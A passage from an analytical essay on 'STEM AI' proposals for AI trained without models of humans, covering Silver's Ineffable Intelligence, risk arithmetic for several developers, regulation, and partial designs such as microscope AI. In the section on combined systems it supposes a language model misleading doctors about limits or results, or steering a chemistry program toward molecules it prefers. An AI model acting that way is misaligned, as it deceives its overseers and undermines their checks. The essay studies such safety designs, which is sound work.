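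In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of Silver's investors, support this with the example of AlphaGo. They write that removing human training data and relying on self-play raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But a better network probably explains much of that gain. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had the same design but started from human games. That score corresponds to a gap of only about 360 points (400 · log₁₀(89/11)).

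Shah and Silver could both be right, because Shah was talking about what it takes to reach human ability and Silver about how far a system can go afterwards. A program that only imitates people will struggle to surpass them, but the leading developers now pretrain on human text and then use reinforcement learning. The OpenAI model that proved in November 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, which no person had known, almost certainly learned from human text first. At least in mathematics, then, starting with human text limits a system less than a strict version of Silver's view implies.

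A weaker version of the claim is more plausible, that human habits may lead a system away from ideas it would otherwise have found, such as the corner sequences AlphaGo Zero came to prefer. However, training competitiveness depends on how long training takes as well as on the final result. If the leading developer is one year ahead and training from scratch takes three years longer, it will lose its lead long before it can benefit from a higher limit on capability.

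Hubinger also noted that it was uncertain whether powerful AI could be built without reinforcement learning in a complex world. Such training is inefficient, because the agent has to generate its data by acting and learns little from each attempt. If it were necessary, every developer would have to do it, and the restricted developer's only disadvantage would be the extra practice needed to replace pretraining. Nobody has measured how much extra practice a general system would need.

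### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build a general system from scratch. It launched in London in April 2026 with $1.1 billion from investors, Europe's largest ever seed round (a startup's first major funding), according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, gives a valuation of $5.1 billion, including the new money, in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Silver has promised to give away everything he earns from his shares.

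The venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Google, NVIDIA and the British government also invested. The government's fund, Sovereign AI (2026), is also providing access to the UK's largest AI supercomputers. NVIDIA is working with the company on systems for large-scale reinforcement learning. In June, Stanciuc reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026) that Google Cloud would be the company's infrastructure partner.

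*Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, September 2026) reports that four of the company's six senior hires came from Google DeepMind, including Junhyuk Oh, who runs reinforcement learning, and Wojciech Czarnecki, who oversees the science team. Oh, Czarnecki and Chris Apps worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so they know how hard StarCraft II was to learn without human games. Oh was also one of the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, which Kahn takes as a sign that Ineffable will try to automate some of its own research.

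The company plans to build what Silver calls a superlearner, which would discover everything from basic movements to scientific breakthroughs through its own experience. Huang and Lin write that it will use no pretraining or imitation, and that it could rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology and then go beyond them. It would learn in "a world built to teach it". Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) mentions "engineering environments". Neither investor explains what such a world would contain, or how people would communicate with a system that had invented its own language.

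The investors' statements and Kahn's article report no research results from the new company. Their evidence is Silver's earlier work at DeepMind, some of which relied on human data. For example, Lightspeed presents AlphaProof as a step away from imitation, but AlphaProof relied on human text and human-written problems.

Ineffable leaves out human data to make its AI more capable, and any safety benefit is secondary. Huang and Lin don't mention safety, and Lightspeed discusses it only briefly, praising Silver's careful attitude without describing a method. The plan also differs from Kumar and Garrabrant's, which called for a system that knew as little as possible about minds. A superlearner that reinvented language would need someone to talk to, if only copies of itself, so it would probably learn a lot about agents before it ever met a person.

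Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed have also founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital, they consider artificial training data "a big mistake". They also think every simulator leaves out too much, so their agents would have to learn in the real world, where it would be hard to keep them ignorant of people. The two companies could show that human data is unnecessary without showing that a system can do without a model of humans.

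### What a science-only system could do

Hubinger thought restricting a system to science, engineering and mathematics could severely limit its uses, but the remaining uses might be worth more than everything other kinds of advanced AI could offer. His examples were protein folding and nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. A system very good at such problems might cure major illnesses. For someone who wanted advanced AI mainly for these benefits, STEM AI could be a perfectly good substitute for other kinds.

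Most of what people now ask AI to do falls outside this range. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, while programming accounted for about 4% of messages. In Anthropic's usage reports from 2025 and early 2026, computing and mathematics made up roughly a third of conversations with Claude, which is more popular with programmers. These shares may have changed since, as AI agents have taken on longer programming jobs.

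Even the technical share includes work that requires knowledge of people. Designing a booking website, for example, involves guessing what customers will find confusing, while repairing a function until it passes a fixed set of tests requires no such knowledge. As a rough estimate, tasks that don't require knowledge of people make up less than a tenth of ChatGPT's use and less than a third of Claude's. Users write nearly all of these requests in ordinary language, so a system trained without human data would need someone to translate them first.

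The number of conversations is a poor measure of value, however. Thousands of people might use a chatbot to improve their emails on the same day that one chemist uses a narrow program to find a new antibiotic. The restriction would be costly for a company that sells a general assistant, but much less so for one that sells drugs or materials.

Hubinger's more serious objection was that a STEM AI couldn't help developers align later AIs. It is the only one of the 11 proposals with this problem, because its safety depends on never modeling people, and aligning an AI with people requires modeling them. Researchers could still give it well-defined mathematical questions, such as whether a given program can ever exceed a given limit, but they would have to work out themselves which limits keep people safe.

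In the meantime, its discoveries could make powerful AI easier for everyone to build. Hubinger suggested focusing the system on technologies that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). It was unclear how far this was possible or how much it would help.

### Garrabrant's three-part case

Garrabrant knew that a restricted system might not be competitive, and made a more modest case for studying it. Perhaps developers can build a highly capable system that only does science. Perhaps it would be safer than one that models people. And perhaps what it could do would be enough to secure humanity's future. The chance that all of this is true is

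P(can be built) × P(safer, if built) × P(enough, if built and safer)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 40%, 60% and 20% gives 4.8%. Garrabrant gave no figures for the separate claims, but put a small, non-negligible probability on saving the world with systems that don't model people. Garrabrant thought this was enough for the idea to deserve a lot of attention.

Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim, but their main disagreement was about the alternative. Shah wanted to improve the way developers were already building AI, using methods that were likely to work and might halve the risk. Taking the whole plan into account, Shah thought iterated distillation and amplification, in which people and AI assistants solve problems together, was over a hundred times more likely to succeed than the restricted approach.

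How much a long shot is worth depends on how good the main plan is. If two plans succeed independently with probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose the restricted approach has an independent 5% chance of success. If the main plan has a 60% chance, trying both raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 60% to 62%. If the main plan also has only a 5% chance, trying both almost doubles the overall chance, to 9.75%. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every plan, so he wanted researchers to keep looking at both. Shah was optimistic about the main plan and wouldn't have put resources into the restricted one.

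Steven Byrnes, who was in the audience, asked how such a system could matter. He thought an AI that couldn't interact with people seemed uncompetitive, and unable either to take over the world or to solve the whole alignment problem. Shah agreed that it would probably be uncompetitive, but didn't rule out that someone could use great scientific knowledge to gain great influence.

Garrabrant's most concrete answer was brain scanning. A restricted AI would design the scanners and computers needed to run copies of human minds, and the copies would then work on alignment. Garrabrant imagined a huge tree of copies, each answering a question by passing parts of it to others. Donald Hobson, another participant, asked why not simply copy a group of safety researchers and have them work for a hundred simulated years in five minutes. The copies would have to think roughly ten million times faster than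 people.

This plan is attractive because human judgment would come from actual people, so the AI would never have to learn it. Garrabrant called the plan silly and meant it only as a proof of concept. Nobody in the discussion knew how to get from a system that answers mathematical questions to a reliable brain scanner. Some participants also doubted that a large tree of copies would preserve human values, since ideas might spread through it by being catchy.

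Brain scanning would also make the restriction harder to keep. A system can design a better microscope using only physics and chemistry, but checking that a scan has captured everything important requires knowledge of how brain cells produce thoughts and behaviour. An AI that could run a faithful copy of a brain would contain an extremely detailed human model. Developers would need to limit the AI to designing the hardware and leave the rest to human neuroscientists.

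Byrnes found the example helpful but wasn't fully convinced, and asked for others. Garrabrant couldn't offer one based on known physics, but described an imaginary world in which solving a single mathematical puzzle would unlock unlimited computing power, to show that whether science is enough depends on what the universe allows.

Other participants discussed using new technology to gain power. Ben Pace thought that someone who had invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have gained a great strategic advantage. Shah thought this would be hard for anyone who wasn't already a major power, and Hobson couldn't see how to do it without massive destruction. Joe Collman raised a more basic problem, which was that whoever gained control would still have to make AI safe afterwards. Hubinger answered that a developer with such an advantage could invest heavily in aligning other, more competitive kinds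 of AI. The advantage would have to last as long as that research takes.

### One careful developer among five

Suppose that five developers are building advanced AI and that each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%

If one developer accepts the restriction and cuts its own risk to 1%, the total becomes

1 − 0.99 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 19.4%

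That developer has removed four-fifths of its own risk but only about a seventh of the total. The next table continues the calculation.

| Developers who accept the restriction | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% |
| 1 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 16.0% |
| 3 | 12.4% |
| 4 | 8.7% |
| 5 | 4.9% |

These numbers are only an illustration. The calculation assumes that the developers' risks are independent and equal, that one developer's catastrophe harms everyone, and that no developer can prevent another's. It also assumes that the restriction reduces risk to 1% and doesn't affect what the other developers do.

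The assumption of independence matters because developers use similar methods and could all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, either all the unrestricted systems cause a catastrophe or none of them do. The total risk would then be only 5%, but a single developer who accepted the restriction couldn't lower it, because there would still be a 5% chance that the other four fail together.

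The effect on other developers could matter even more. If a restricted system's discoveries helped the other four build more powerful AI and raised their risk from 5% to 6% each, the total would be

1 − 0.99 × 0.94⁴ ≈ 22.7%

This is slightly higher than if nobody had accepted the restriction. But if the discoveries led to better safety research and reduced each of the other developers' risk to 3%, the total would fall to 12.4%, the same as if three developers had accepted the restriction. A developer considering the restriction should therefore think at least as hard about who will use its results as about its own system.

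Customers could also undo some of the benefit. If a company stopped offering a general assistant, its users would probably move to a competitor, which would then have more money for training. Shah also pointed out that developers would have started using human feedback even if nobody had worried about safety, because it is much easier than writing down a reward. Garrabrant conceded the point. A restricted developer would be tempted to give up the restriction for the same reason.

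### Agreements, laws and better products

An agreement among developers would reduce the risk more than one developer acting alone. In the illustration, the risk is 19.4% with one restricted developer and 4.9% with five. But each developer would do better commercially by staying out while the others accepted the limits, so each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

Inspectors could check training data more easily than they could check what a system thinks about. They could examine records of everything that went into a system trained from scratch, and a few books' worth of human conversation would be a clear violation. A rule that allowed scientific writing and banned only models of humans would be much harder to enforce, because no test can yet show that a system lacks such a model. A ban on human data would be simpler, but it would restrict developers more because it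 would exclude every current chatbot.

A law could impose the same limits on everyone within a country. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is a precedent for treating AI systems differently according to their training data. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

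That rule did the opposite of what Kumar and Garrabrant's argument would suggest. It treated a model trained on biology as more worrying than a chatbot of the same size, because of what people might do with its answers. A law that regulated systems without human models more lightly would have to account for this danger. It might, for example, relax the requirements to test whether a system manipulates people but keep those that cover weapons.

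No agreement or law would be needed if restricted systems were better. Developers of Go programs voluntarily stopped training on human games once self-play gave stronger results. If Silver's superlearner overtook language models, other companies would have a commercial reason to train without human data too.

This would solve the training competitiveness problem, but the resulting systems might not be safe. Customers would still want help with teaching, management and other jobs where people define success. Companies would therefore have good reason to let a successful superlearner study people after its initial training. An agent that learned this way would know how people think without having learned to imitate them, the combination Byrnes considers most dangerous.

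### Partial versions

A developer can get some of the benefits without giving up general AI. The table compares four options, from least to most restrictive.

| Option | Main cost to the developer | Where a human model could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scientific tools beside a general model | Building and maintaining each tool | The general model |
| Components without human models inside a larger system | Dividing each job into parts | The part that talks to people |
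| A predictor that people study but never allow to act | No automated work | The predictor, if it learned from human text |
| A STEM AI instead of a general model | Most current uses | Nowhere, if the inspection works |

Separate tools are already competitive. AlphaFold beat every other method at predicting protein shapes, and a company can sell such a program alongside a chatbot. But because the company still sells the chatbot, the program does little to reduce the chatbot's risks. In the illustration with five developers, a company that added a protein predictor to its products would still have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Separate tools reduce risk only when the company uses them for work it would otherwise have given to a general model.

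Replacing a general model with narrow programs is most useful where mistakes would be worst. For example, a laboratory could let a narrow program operate its equipment and allow the general model only to read the results. As a further safeguard, Hubinger discusses training narrow systems to stop when a situation looks too different from their training. How much narrow programs can replace general models depends on whether customers need one system that does everything. If a hospital can do its work with 20 specialised programs, it has less reason to buy a general one.

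Developers can also combine the two. If a company wants a new painkiller, a language model could read patients' reports, help doctors decide how much drowsiness is acceptable, and turn that decision into numerical limits. A chemistry program with no model of humans would then search for molecules that meet those limits. Robots already divide work similarly when a language model supervises a controller that learned to move in a simulator.

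The combined system still understands people, and the language model could mislead the doctors about the limits or the results. But the chemistry program couldn't choose a molecule based on how persuasive it would be to people. If the doctors can see the program's measurements directly, they have evidence that the language model hasn't shaped. They lose much of this protection if they read only the language model's summary, or if they let the language model rewrite the limits until the program produces a molecule the language model prefers.

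Hubinger's *microscope AI* is a different compromise. Developers train a network only to make predictions and never let it act. They then use transparency tools to find out what it has learned, and people make the decisions. The experiment in which grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero's network is a small example, although AlphaZero was built to play.

Microscope AI could be competitive when a few decisions matter a great deal, as in running a company or planning research, because a person can feasibly make each one. It would be useless for controlling a robot or answering millions of customers. Developers could train the predictor on human text, since they would rely on its inability to act rather than its ignorance of people. They would have to stop the training if their tools showed that the network had begun to search for ways to reach a goal, and Hubinger wasn't sure that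 anyone could separate this kind of search from ordinary prediction. To predict the best move, for example, a network probably has to search for it.
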